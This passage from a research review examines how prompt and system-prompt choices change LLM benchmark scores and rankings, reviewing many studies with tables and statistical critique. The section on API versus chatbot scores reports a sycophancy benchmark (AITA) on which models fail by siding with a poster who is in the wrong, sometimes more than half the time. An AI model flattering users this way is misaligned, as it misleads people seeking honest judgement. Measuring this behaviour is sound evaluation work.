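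| Model | HELM baseline | DSPy layout | Step by step | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Gain from baseline to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
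| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The gain averaged about 6 points. It was smallest for o3 Mini, the only one of the six that ran as a reasoning model, and largest for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. The six models rank in the same order by average score in every column, but the gaps between them change. For example, Qwen3 4B trails o3 Mini by 23 points under the baseline and by 13 when each uses its best method.

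The order changed more often on individual benchmarks, shifting on five of the seven when Aali and colleagues gave each model its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the baseline, 77.1% (±3.1) to 76.3% (±2.7). With their best prompts, Claude led 80.6% (±2.4) to 78.4% (±3.1). The reversal is best read as two near-ties, because the 95% intervals overlap both times. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, especially as both models answered the same 1,000 questions, but the researchers used paired tests only for the gains from prompting, not for the gaps between models.

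Two other results are firmer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 2.9 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, and the intervals no longer overlapped. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude went from 13 points behind o3 Mini (21.0% against 34.0%) to 0.6 points ahead. The baseline prompt did not ask models to work through the calculation, which probably held Claude back more because o3 Mini reasons before it answers anyway.

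### How much one shared instruction achieves

These three ranking changes also appear when every model gets the same instruction to reason step by step. With that instruction, Claude leads o3 Mini by 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.1 on MedCalc-Bench, and GPT-4o leads Gemini by 7.6 on GSM8K. Claude's lead on MMLU-Pro is larger than when each model has its best prompt.

The shared instruction also produced nearly all of the average gain, adding 5.7 points over the baseline, compared with 6.1 points when each model used its best method. The two optimisers together averaged only 0.1 points more than the shared instruction.

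Under the baseline, models scored between 2.3 and 12.6 points below their best averages, so the average gap between two models could be wrong by as much as 10.3 points. Under the shared step-by-step instruction, they scored between 0 and 1.4 points below, so no gap could be wrong by more than 1.4 points. The best averages come from only the five methods in the study, and a wider search might have found better prompts.

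This result strongly supports uniform prompting, because a better common prompt corrected most of the baseline's unequal effect on the models without any tuning. It also added only 164 tokens to each question, while the optimisers added more than 1,700. A further test on MedCalc-Bench supports the view that the improvement came from asking for reasoning. With instructions and examples held the same, prompts that asked for reasoning raised average accuracy from 8.7% to 21.7% for Qwen3 4B and from 19.9% to 26.8% for GPT-4o.

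This evidence comes mostly from short answers and from models that did not reason unless asked. On IFEval, which tests checkable instructions, fitting the prompt with MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score to 78.8%, from 75.3% with the step-by-step request. Fitting might help more on longer tasks. It may help less with reasoning models, since o3 Mini gained little from it.

HELM's designers used plain prompts, Aali and colleagues recount, because they wanted to encourage models that do not need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does badly with an ordinary prompt has a real fault that most users will run into. That seems right for a ranking meant to help ordinary users choose a model. It is a weak argument when testing for dangerous capabilities, because someone who wants to misuse a model may be willing to search for a prompt that works.

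### Equal tuning budgets

A fitted comparison can favor whichever model's prompt was tuned the most. On IFEval, for example, Qwen3 4B with its tuned prompt slightly exceeded DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's leaderboard. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger, but nobody had tuned a prompt for it in that comparison. Aali and colleagues reasonably use the result to show how competitive a small model can look with a good prompt, but it does not show that the small model is better.

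Supporters of fitting can reply that every model should get an equal tuning budget, with the same optimiser, number of trials and training questions. Aali and colleagues did this in their main experiment. Even their most expensive optimisation run cost less than $10, so cost doesn't justify tuning only one model on benchmarks of this kind. They also warn that people may game leaderboards unless evaluators take precautions, such as reporting how much searching they did.

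Even with equal budgets, researchers must choose an optimiser, and an optimiser can suit one model better than another. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 4B scored 68.6% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% when MIPROv2 optimised their prompts. With GEPA, which uses a language model's reflections on earlier results to revise the prompt, they scored 55.1% and 63.4%. Qwen3 4B therefore led by 12 points with MIPROv2 but trailed by 8 with GEPA. Under the shared step-by-step instruction, Llama led by 2.3 points. Fitting the prompt to each model replaced an interaction between model and prompt with a larger one here between model and optimiser.

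To guard against a failed prompt search, evaluators could keep a fitted prompt only if it does better than the shared prompt on validation questions. They could also run several optimisers and choose between the resulting prompts in the same way. Either step would make one failed search less likely to decide the ranking, provided there are enough validation questions to detect the failure.

When testing for a dangerous capability, searching hard enough for a prompt that elicits it matters more than searching equally hard on every model. Equal but insufficient search effort could make every model look safe. A better standard would be to search at least as hard as a capable attacker, even if some models then need more work than others.

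### Held-out data and noisy choices

A search can also pick a prompt that does well on the tuning questions by luck. Testing on held-out questions keeps that luck from inflating the reported score, but doesn't improve the prompt. This may explain Llama's 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, which was 8 points below the model's baseline score and 12 below its score with the shared step-by-step instruction.

The researchers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions for that benchmark. At an accuracy of 65%, a score on 35 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so a poor prompt could easily have scored highest. Its poor performance became clear only on the 1,000 test questions, after the search had ended. Chance is only a plausible explanation, though, because MIPROv2 caused no comparable drop in the other five models, which had the same small sets.

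Aali and colleagues report that neither optimiser saw the test questions. But they picked each model's best method by its test score, so chance can inflate the best result. The five MMLU-Pro scores for o3 Mini ranged from 76.1% to 78.4%, a spread that noise could produce, and the comparison of best prompts uses the highest. Choosing the method on validation data would have avoided this bias.

The GPQA questions used for tuning and testing may also overlap, because the study lists 448 for tuning and 446 for testing, while the main version of GPQA has only 448 in total. Any overlap seems to have made little difference, because both optimisers averaged slightly below the shared step-by-step instruction on GPQA.

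In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined how reliably an evaluator can identify a model's best prompt. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and the general-knowledge test MMLU, varying the task instruction, the guidance on reasoning and the answer format. They then tested three small open models on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. Even with 200 questions, the prompt that won most often came first in only one to three of the five samples. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, a different prompt won in each of the five samples.

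Du and colleagues found that most of this instability was among prompts with similar average scores, while clearly poor prompts consistently showed up as poor. If the best few prompts are nearly equal, an evaluator who picks the wrong one still gets close to the model's best score, so the instability does little harm to fitting.

Du and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule for choosing prompts. It subtracts the standard error from a prompt's average score over several samples, so an erratic prompt needs a higher average to win. They chose prompts on four samples and tested them on the fifth, rotating which sample they left out. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the cautious rule beat choosing the highest average in six, lost in four and tied in eight. Its largest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with 50 questions, from 22.8% to 31.2%, but results there varied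 so much between samples that the gain could be due to chance.

Noise in choosing a prompt matters mainly when two models have similar scores. With fitted prompts, the evaluator makes a separate noisy choice for each model instead of one choice for both, and if either model scores a point or two lower than it could have, that can change which one leads.

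## The case for testing each model under many prompts

Evaluators usually score each model under a single prompt, whether they share one prompt across models or fit one to each. A third approach treats that prompt as one sample from the many that a sensible person could have written, so evaluators run each model under a set of prompts and report how it performs across the set. This approach can extend uniform prompting, because all the models can share the same set.

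The main benefit of testing under many prompts is that averaging reduces the interaction between model and prompt, which sharing a single prompt does not. Over the whole set of prompts, each model's interactions sum to zero by definition, so the average gap between two models is the difference in their model effects plus noise. If the evaluator can test only a random sample from a large pool of prompts, some of the interaction remains, but its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Suppose the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 3 points. The gap on a single prompt then typically differs from the average gap by about 3 points, while the mean over ten prompts differs from it by about 1.

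The studies that developed this approach varied the task instruction, the formatting, the worked examples or the answer options, but none isolated the effect of the system prompt.

### Formatting and paraphrases

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitalization of a label, the punctuation after it, the spacing between fields, and whether answer options had letters or Roman numerals. They kept the wording of the instruction and the worked examples fixed. They tested five open models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks.

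With ten random formats per task, the median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst format was 7.5 points. In the most extreme case, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by 76 points. Some of the typical difference is chance. If ten equally good formats were each tested on 1,000 questions and their errors were independent, the best and worst would differ by nearly 5 points. The chance difference would be smaller here because every format was tested on the same questions. But testing more than ten formats would have found larger differences.

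For comparing models, it matters more that a change in prompt format can reverse their ranking. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, which led Sclar and colleagues to question comparisons that rest on one arbitrary format.

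Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the task instruction instead. They collected 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. The main part of the study used 16 open models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers removed the faulty ones by hand, leaving an average of 240 instructions per task for LMentry, a set of simple word puzzles, and 175 for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. The researchers tested each instruction on 100 questions.

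To measure whether different instructions rank the models in the same order, they used a statistic called Kendall's W. With m instructions and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks over all the instructions and R̄ the average of those sums. Then:

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 if every instruction produces the same ranking of the models and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. Testing on only 100 questions lowers W somewhat, because models with similar abilities swap ranks by chance.

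Mizrahi and colleagues also found that 15 of these 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions whose model rankings disagreed more than they agreed. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 175 instructions form more than 15,000 pairs, and the most discordant pair can disagree this much even if most pairs agree. A single edit shows more clearly that even two sizes of the same model can react in opposite ways. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46.

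All these models are old. The 16 open models in the main part of Mizrahi and colleagues' study date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 15 billion parameters. Their results show that large interactions can occur, but are weak evidence of how large these interactions are in current models.

### Average, best and worst

Testing each model under many prompts produces many scores per model, which evaluators must summarise to rank the models. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on who will use it, and they propose three summaries. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

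| Metric | Formula | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance (AvgP) | Mean score over all prompts | Reporting how a new model copes with varied wording |
| Maximum performance (MaxP) | Highest score under any prompt | Choosing a model for an application that will use one well-chosen template |
| Combined performance score (CPS) | MaxP × (1 − (MaxP − AvgP)) | Choosing a model for a platform with many tasks, or for a chatbot whose users see the prompts |

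The combined score multiplies a model's best result by one minus the gap between that result and the model's average. On an LMentry task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the best maximum performance, at 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15. Their combined scores are about 0.32 and 0.30. Multiplying the two quantities is a convenient convention, and a developer who knows how serious a failure would be could weigh them better.

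Scores across prompts can also be summarised by quantiles. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, suggest the median for typical use, the 95% quantile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile for a user with no experience of writing prompts. The choice of summary can change which model ranks higher. In the earlier two-model example, B has the higher average (73 to 72), maximum (78 to 74) and combined score (0.741 to 0.725), but A has the higher minimum (70 to 68).

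A model's maximum score across prompts is partly due to luck. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that guesses on 100 two-option questions. Its expected score is 50% with one prompt, but more than 57% with the best of ten. With 240 prompts, about as many as Mizrahi and colleagues had for each LMentry task, its best score would be around 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the winning prompt on new questions.

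Some recent work reports several summaries of a model's scores across prompts. For example, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) gives the worst, average and best scores, which were 0.742, 0.785 and 0.804 for one version of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Evidence from larger models

*ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B under many prompts that preserved each question's meaning. The standard deviation of a model's score across prompts ranged from about 1.7 to 7 points on GPQA-Diamond and from less than 1 point to nearly 6 on MMLU. The models' score distributions often overlapped, so someone could pick a prompt to support a preferred ranking.

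GPQA-Diamond is so short that a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points could come largely from randomness between runs, but 7 points is harder to explain that way. Some of these models were therefore probably still quite sensitive to prompts, and others hardly at all. Newer models have since replaced all five, and Epoch AI may well be right that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks.

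Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, alongside GPT-4o in *Instance-level Randomization*. They gave each model eight different sets of worked examples on each of three benchmarks. The best and worst runs differed by 7 to 12 points, and every difference was statistically significant. But the researchers picked the best and worst of eight runs and then tested the difference between them, which makes significance much easier to reach. Two of the benchmarks also had only 100 questions. At 85% accuracy, the best and worst of eight independent 100-question runs would differ by about 10 points through chance alone.

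### Estimating many scores from few answers

Testing a model under 100 templates normally costs 100 times as much as testing it under one. PromptEval, the method that Polo and colleagues developed, estimates all 100 scores from a small fraction of the answers. Imagine a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question. A cell contains 1 if the model answers that question correctly with that template, and 0 if it does not. A template's score is the average of its row. PromptEval fills in a few cells and estimates the rest:

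1. It spreads the budget evenly. It repeatedly takes a template with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with a question that also has few answers.
2. It fits a formula to the answers. The probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)), where θᵢ measures how well template i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. This is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in the place of pupils.
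3. It completes each row. A template's estimated score is the average of its real results on the questions the model answered and the predicted probabilities for the others.
4. It sorts the estimated scores and reads off the median or any other quantile.

With 200 answers and 100 templates, each template gets two answers, whose average can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval does better because it uses the results from other templates to estimate how easy those two questions were. More elaborate versions also use a description of each template, such as its number of line breaks or a list of numbers that represents its text, so that results from one template help predict those of similar ones. Fitting takes a few seconds on a laptop.

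Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete grids. They ran 15 open models on MMLU's 57 subjects with 100 templates, and used existing data with up to 259 templates for LMentry and BIG-bench Hard. On all three benchmarks, 200 answers were generally enough to estimate the median accurately. That is less than 1% of the grid for an MMLU subject. The extremes needed more answers, and Polo and colleagues estimate that accurate quantiles in general take as many answers as two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations. PromptEval is therefore better suited to finding a model's typical score than its best or worst.

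They also proved that the errors vanish as the numbers of templates and questions grow, if the formula is correct. That condition is strong, because the basic formula assumes that a template which helps on one question helps on all of them by the same amount in log-odds. A template that helps with arithmetic but hurts performance on reading questions would violate that assumption.

In the full MMLU grid, scores averaged over all subjects varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every one. Within a single subject, scores under the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points, and the best templates varied between models. Chance accounts for part of this variation, since a subject has only about 250 questions on average. A single shared prompt therefore seems adequate for finding a clear leader on a broad benchmark, but not for ranking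 models on one of its subjects.

### A new prompt for every question

Li and colleagues mix prompts within a single run, a method they call instance-level randomisation. For each question, they randomly draw a task description, a prompt format, worked examples and labels for the answer options. They then average the scores from a few such runs.

It works because it stops one prompt from pushing many answers in the same direction. Suppose that the result on each of m questions has variance v, and that the results on any two questions have correlation ρ. Then:

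variance of the score = (v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as the benchmark grows, but if ρ is positive, it never falls below vρ, however many questions there are. A shared prompt tends to make ρ positive, since a format that confuses the model on one question probably confuses it on others. Even a small correlation can affect the variance more than the number of questions does. With v = 0.2, ρ = 0.01 and 1,000 questions, the standard deviation of the score is 4.7 points, compared with 1.4 points if ρ were zero.

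Li and colleagues studied two tests of common sense, Winogrande and HellaSwag. When they drew settings separately for each question, the correlation between questions fell by roughly half on Winogrande and about three-quarters on HellaSwag, while the variance on individual questions hardly changed.

They report that their method needs about three runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points, while the earlier approach needs about 6.5. Question-by-question randomisation explains only part of this reduction, because their method also varied several settings, while the earlier approach varied just one between runs. An intermediate version that varied several settings but kept them fixed within each run also beat the earlier approach.

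Li and colleagues also calculate how often an observed ranking would reverse the true one. Let δ be the true gap between models A and B, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of their scores across settings, and r the correlation between those scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, then:

probability of reversal = Φ(−|δ| / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When all the settings varied, randomising by question reduced the area under the curve of this probability against δ by 12% to 32% on four benchmarks.

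We can also use the formula to calculate how much sharing a prompt helps. Suppose the true gap is 2 points and both standard deviations are 3. If A and B receive separately drawn prompts, r is zero and the ranking is wrong 32% of the time. If they share a prompt and react to it similarly, with r = 0.8, this falls to 15%. If they share a prompt but react in opposite ways, with r = −0.5, it rises to 35%, so sharing does slight harm. This may happen in practice, since Li and colleagues found a moderately strong negative correlation between Llama3-8B and Qwen2-72B when they changed the worked examples.

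Other evaluators had already used parts of this idea. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, resamples the paraphrases, the worked examples and their order. Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each question to estimate the average performance of four OpenAI models.

There is a reasonable case against randomising by question. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM framework, uses the same worked examples for every question because this better reflects how people use such examples in practice. Someone who builds an application typically writes one prompt and keeps it, so their results depend on that prompt's quirks. Randomising by question estimates the average over many such people but hides how much their results differ. This is often acceptable when the goal is to rank models. An evaluator can also draw one random setting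 per question and give it to every model, which keeps the comparison uniform.

### Thousands of versions of each question

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025) released *DOVE*, a dataset of more than 250 million model answers that shows what happens when several features of a prompt change together. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied five features: the wording of the instruction (13 versions), the separator between options (7), the labels on the options (6), the order of the options (6), and whether the prompt included worked examples (2). This makes 6,552 versions of each question. The main models were again small: three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and one each from the OLMo and Mistral families.

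Every prompt feature mattered even after averaging over the other four. Instruction wording alone changed Mistral's accuracy by up to 8 points. Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but only the third-best for Mistral. Including five worked examples made scores more consistent, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points on the datasets that Habba and colleagues plotted.

On HellaSwag, the OLMo model's accuracy ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This is the most striking figure but also the least trustworthy, because one of the option orders always puts the correct answer first, and a model that tends to choose the first option would score almost perfectly under it. Prompts that use this order expose a bias in the model, but they do not belong in an average meant to represent ordinary use.

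Habba and colleagues also found questions that a model answered correctly under every version of the prompt, and others that it always got wrong. Failing a question under thousands of prompts is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than failing it under one. Testing with a large set of prompts can therefore serve some of the purpose of capability elicitation without a separate search for each model.

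### The cost of many prompts

Running every model on every prompt can be expensive. DOVE took about 5,000 GPU hours and would cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service, even though its models are small. Mizrahi and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of their main experiment partly because running everything on GPT-4 would have cost thousands of dollars.

A comparison of models rarely needs to run every question under every prompt. Drawing a random prompt for each question adds no model calls, since the model still answers each question once. PromptEval needs a few times as many model calls as an ordinary test. Lior and colleagues offer a way to decide how many prompts are enough. The evaluator runs a small reference model under 100 random prompts and treats the result as the truth, then draws smaller samples from those 100 to find the smallest size that reliably comes within a chosen margin,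 such as 1 point. Used as the reference model, Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe estimate of the number of prompts needed for Llama 3.3 70B.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the model. If the errors are roughly normal, estimating a model's true average score to within 1 point with 90% confidence takes about 8 prompts for the model whose scores varied least in Lior and colleagues' tests on GPQA-Diamond, and about 140 for the one whose scores varied most. Their procedure could not return a figure of 140 because its reference sample has only 100 prompts. Ranking models may take fewer prompts, since the part of the prompt effect that two models share cancels when both receive the same prompts.

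### Faulty and unlikely prompts

Automatic paraphrasing can change the task. Mizrahi and colleagues judged 10% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's paraphrases for LMentry to be wrong, and about 16% of those for BIG-bench Hard. They compared the models' rankings before and after removing the faulty paraphrases. The average rank correlation was between 0.95 and 0.99 for all three metrics, so the errors barely affected the order. They left out one LMentry task whose rankings did change. They attributed the change mostly to a fault in the benchmark's grading script. This is good evidence that evaluators can skip checking paraphrases by hand when they rank models on tasks like these. Checking matters more for maximum and minimum scores, which can depend on a single faulty prompt.

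A plain average over paraphrases may understate what a careful user gets, because even a faithful paraphrase may be one that nobody would choose. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, the benchmark's original instructions scored higher than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and by an average of 21 points for davinci, the oldest model. Benchmark authors presumably take some care over their instructions, and so do many developers. Open models based on LLaMA had competitive best scores on LMentry but low averages, because they gave almost no correct answers under many paraphrases. Some of those near-zero scores may be due to faulty grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the measured prompt sensitivity to this problem.

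Supporters can reply that low scores under unusual wording are useful information, since inexperienced users write unusual prompts. Evaluators concerned with careful users can report the median or an upper quantile, which limits the influence of bad prompts. They can also restrict the set of prompts beforehand, as Sclar and colleagues did by including only formats that an ordinary user might choose.

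### Who chooses the set

An evaluator who uses a hundred prompts instead of one still has to choose which hundred. Polo and colleagues list this choice as an open question, and Habba and colleagues say that their five features are only a selection. If one language model writes all the paraphrases, they may share a style that suits some of the tested models better than others. Adding more paraphrases from the same source makes the average more precise but does not remove that bias.

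In principle, models should be tested on a sample of the prompts that people really use, weighted by how often they use them. Li and colleagues define a model's true score this way, as its average over both the questions and the settings that users might choose. In practice, researchers usually weight every prompt equally, which is convenient but isn't based on real use.

Still, an evaluator has less room to favour a model when choosing a set of prompts than when choosing just one. A single odd prompt can reverse a close ranking, but it has little influence on an average over a hundred. To skew that average, an evaluator would need many prompts that favour the same model, and readers can spot such a pattern more easily if the whole set is public. Drawing prompts from several sources and fixing the set before anyone sees the scores would further reduce the risk of favouritism.

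Choosing which prompts to average over is harder for system prompts than for task instructions. Two paraphrases of a task instruction describe the same task, so it makes sense to average over them. But two reasonable system prompts may differ in more than wording. One might be a single sentence about being helpful, and another several pages of rules about tone, sources and when to refuse. Averaging over both would mix performance in two different jobs. An evaluator can avoid this by varying only the wording of one system prompt, but the result then applies only to applications with similar instructions.

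## The case for testing each model with its own default prompt

An evaluator can also run each model with the default system prompt that its developer ships or recommends, even if the defaults differ. On this view, a comparison is fair when each model runs under the conditions it was trained for or is used in. A low score under unfamiliar instructions may be a poor measure of how well a model serves its users.

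A model's "default prompt" can mean several things. Some chat templates, such as Qwen2.5's, insert a prompt when the caller sends none. Some developers recommend a prompt to people who run the model themselves, and for several recent models they recommend an empty one. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, developers write system prompts specific to the product. The default can therefore differ depending on whether it is meant to match how the model was trained or how it is used.

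### Defaults and personas

When Dong and colleagues tested how well 46 models follow instructions, they kept the default system prompt if a model's chat template had one and otherwise left the system message empty. To check this choice, they ran an experiment that varied only the system prompt.

The experiment had six settings, one of which was the default. Three others described a user and told the model to adapt its answers to that person: someone interested in European Union citizenship law, a conservation biologist, and a finance manager who wanted to understand inventory accounting. Of the last two, one told the model that it was a skilled Python programmer, and the other told it that it was highly skilled at following instructions.

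The default prompt tended to give the best results. Some persona prompts lowered scores on the study's strict ten-version measure by up to 8.2%, and telling a model it was good at following instructions did not help. The finance manager prompt significantly lowered Qwen3-8B's scores but had little or no effect on Llama-3.3-70B's. Because of this interaction between model and system prompt, an evaluator who gave both models that prompt would have put Qwen3-8B at a disadvantage.

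However, outperforming personas is weak evidence for a default prompt. Personas are irrelevant to most of the test requests, and they add a task, since the model must suit its answer to a finance manager as well as, say, write a limerick without commas. An evaluator choosing a shared prompt would be more likely to use one neutral sentence or nothing. Qwen3-8B's default is an empty prompt, so its result shows only that giving no instruction works better than giving an irrelevant one. An evaluator who sent every model an empty system prompt, as Epoch AI does, would have treated Qwen3-8B just as well.

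### Taking a shared prompt away

In *One Battle After Another*, Jia, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing a shared system prompt that explained what the task required. Their benchmark, EvolIF, simulates a user who changes topics and instructions over a long conversation and gives up after three failed turns in a row. The researchers ran three models with and without the prompt on 50 of the benchmark's 150 conversations.

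The robustness score is the share of turns in which a model satisfied every instruction, averaged over the conversations. Without the system prompt, the score fell from 61.5% to 52.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 46.3% to 43.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but rose from 35.7% to 37.5% for Llama 4. The models ranked in the same order, but Gemini's lead over Llama shrank from 25.8 percentage points to 14.7.

With only 50 conversations, the small changes for DeepSeek and Llama could be due to chance. Gemini's drop is more convincing, and its average conversation also shortened from 15.6 turns to 11.0.

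Gemini did worse without a system prompt in this experiment, which is evidence that a shared prompt can help one model much more than another. It is not good evidence for testing each model with its default prompt, because the default for a model accessed through an online service is often no system prompt. Removing the prompt also removed information about the task, so the experiment tested more than a change of wording.

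### A model tuned to one prompt

Training can make a model depend much more heavily on a particular prompt. *Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) describes a system built at PayPal that predicts how people will react to a change in a product or policy, then recommends one of five actions: ship, revise, delay, segment or mitigate. One version uses a Qwen3-32B model that the researchers fine-tuned for the system. On the same cases, with the same scoring code, this model scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the application's own prompt. The researchers changed the whole prompt, so the result does not isolate the effect of the system prompt.

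The test had only 11 cases. The model got none right with one prompt and eight right with the other. The 95% intervals for its accuracy are roughly 0–26% and 43–90%. The prompt almost certainly made a difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

We can also infer little about the model's judgement from the swing. With the generic prompt, the models in this test gave answers such as "rollback", which was not one of the five permitted actions and so counted as wrong. Khedar and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had tied the model's answer format to the application's prompt. Of the three models they tested this way, the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B did worst with the generic prompt and best with the application's.

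In a larger experiment, every model received the prompt that the Qwen model had been tuned to. The test used 50 real decisions with known outcomes and was then repeated with an added passage that defined the five actions and discouraged hedging.

| Model | Application's prompt | Same prompt with the actions defined |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-32B | 62% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 80% |
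| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 66% |

With the application's prompt, the fine-tuned model significantly outperformed all three others. Once the prompt defined the actions, none of the differences between it and the others was statistically significant, although 50 cases are too few to show that the models are equally good. (Opus 4.8 also helped to label the cases, which makes its own scores less reliable.)

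A shared prompt can therefore favour the model that was trained on it. Giving each model its own default would not have solved the problem here, because the other three models had no default prompt for choosing among these five actions. A clearer shared prompt did help. It also raised the fine-tuned model's score by 16 points, so the prompt a model was tuned on is not necessarily its best.

### The same models through an API and a chatbot

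Most benchmark scores come from a model's API, the channel through which other software sends it requests, but most people use the same model through a chatbot, with a hidden system prompt and other software around it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues at Stanford (2026) measured how much this difference matters. Between March and May 2026, they put identical questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through both the API and the chatbot, with no system prompt in the API requests.

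Six of the nine benchmarks were older tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, which the researchers cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three were BBQ (social bias), AA-Omniscience (expert knowledge) and AITA (sycophancy). AITA uses pairs of posts about personal conflicts, with the roles reversed in the second post so that the poster is in the wrong. A model fails if it sides with the poster both times. Each system answered every question five times by each route.

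The researchers tried to remove other differences between the two routes:

- **Accounts:** They created new accounts, used one subscription tier per developer, and sent all requests from the same network.
- **Personalisation:** They turned off memory and chat history and started each trial with a fresh browser profile.
- **Tools:** They switched off tools such as web search. Gemini's search could not be turned off, so they told it not to search in both conditions.
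- **Timing:** They submitted each question through both routes within seconds, in case a developer updated a model during the study.
- **Grading:** They reduced all answers to plain text and graded them with the same program. In a manual check of 1,280 answers, a researcher agreed with the program's reading 98.7% of the time.

The paper's main description says that every question began a new chat, but an appendix says that the BBQ questions followed one another in a single conversation. This probably did not matter much, because the researchers repeated BBQ with fresh chats for two systems and found no significant difference. They also found little effect from using different accounts on BBQ or from the time of day.

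### How the scores and rankings changed

API scores were 3.4 points higher on average (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). The table gives each system's simple average over the nine benchmarks. The middle column shows results from a further experiment that added a published version of the chatbot's system prompt to the API requests for five of the systems.

| System | API, no system prompt | API, published system prompt | Chatbot |
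|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 91.4 | – | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 89.7 | 86.8 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 86.0 | 80.3 | 83.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.8 | – | 77.3 |

Every system did worse overall as a chatbot than through the API, but the gap varied widely between benchmarks. It was largest on AITA, at about 12 points, and averaged 2.3 points on the other eight. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% on AITA through the API and 44.2% as a chatbot. In a few cases the chatbot did better, as GPT 5.3 Instant did on BBQ by 2.5 points. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent: two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% for the API.

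Wang and colleagues compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.52 over the nine benchmarks, ranging from 0.07 on GSM8K to 0.96 on TruthfulQA and AA-Omniscience.

The low average makes the rankings look more unstable than they are. On GSM8K, all seven API scores were within 1.2 points of one another, or about three questions out of 237, so chance alone could easily reorder them. On AA-Omniscience, where API scores ranged from 14% to 63%, the order hardly changed. The overall averages in the table also give almost the same ranking by both routes, except that Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ties with GPT 5.4 Thinking.

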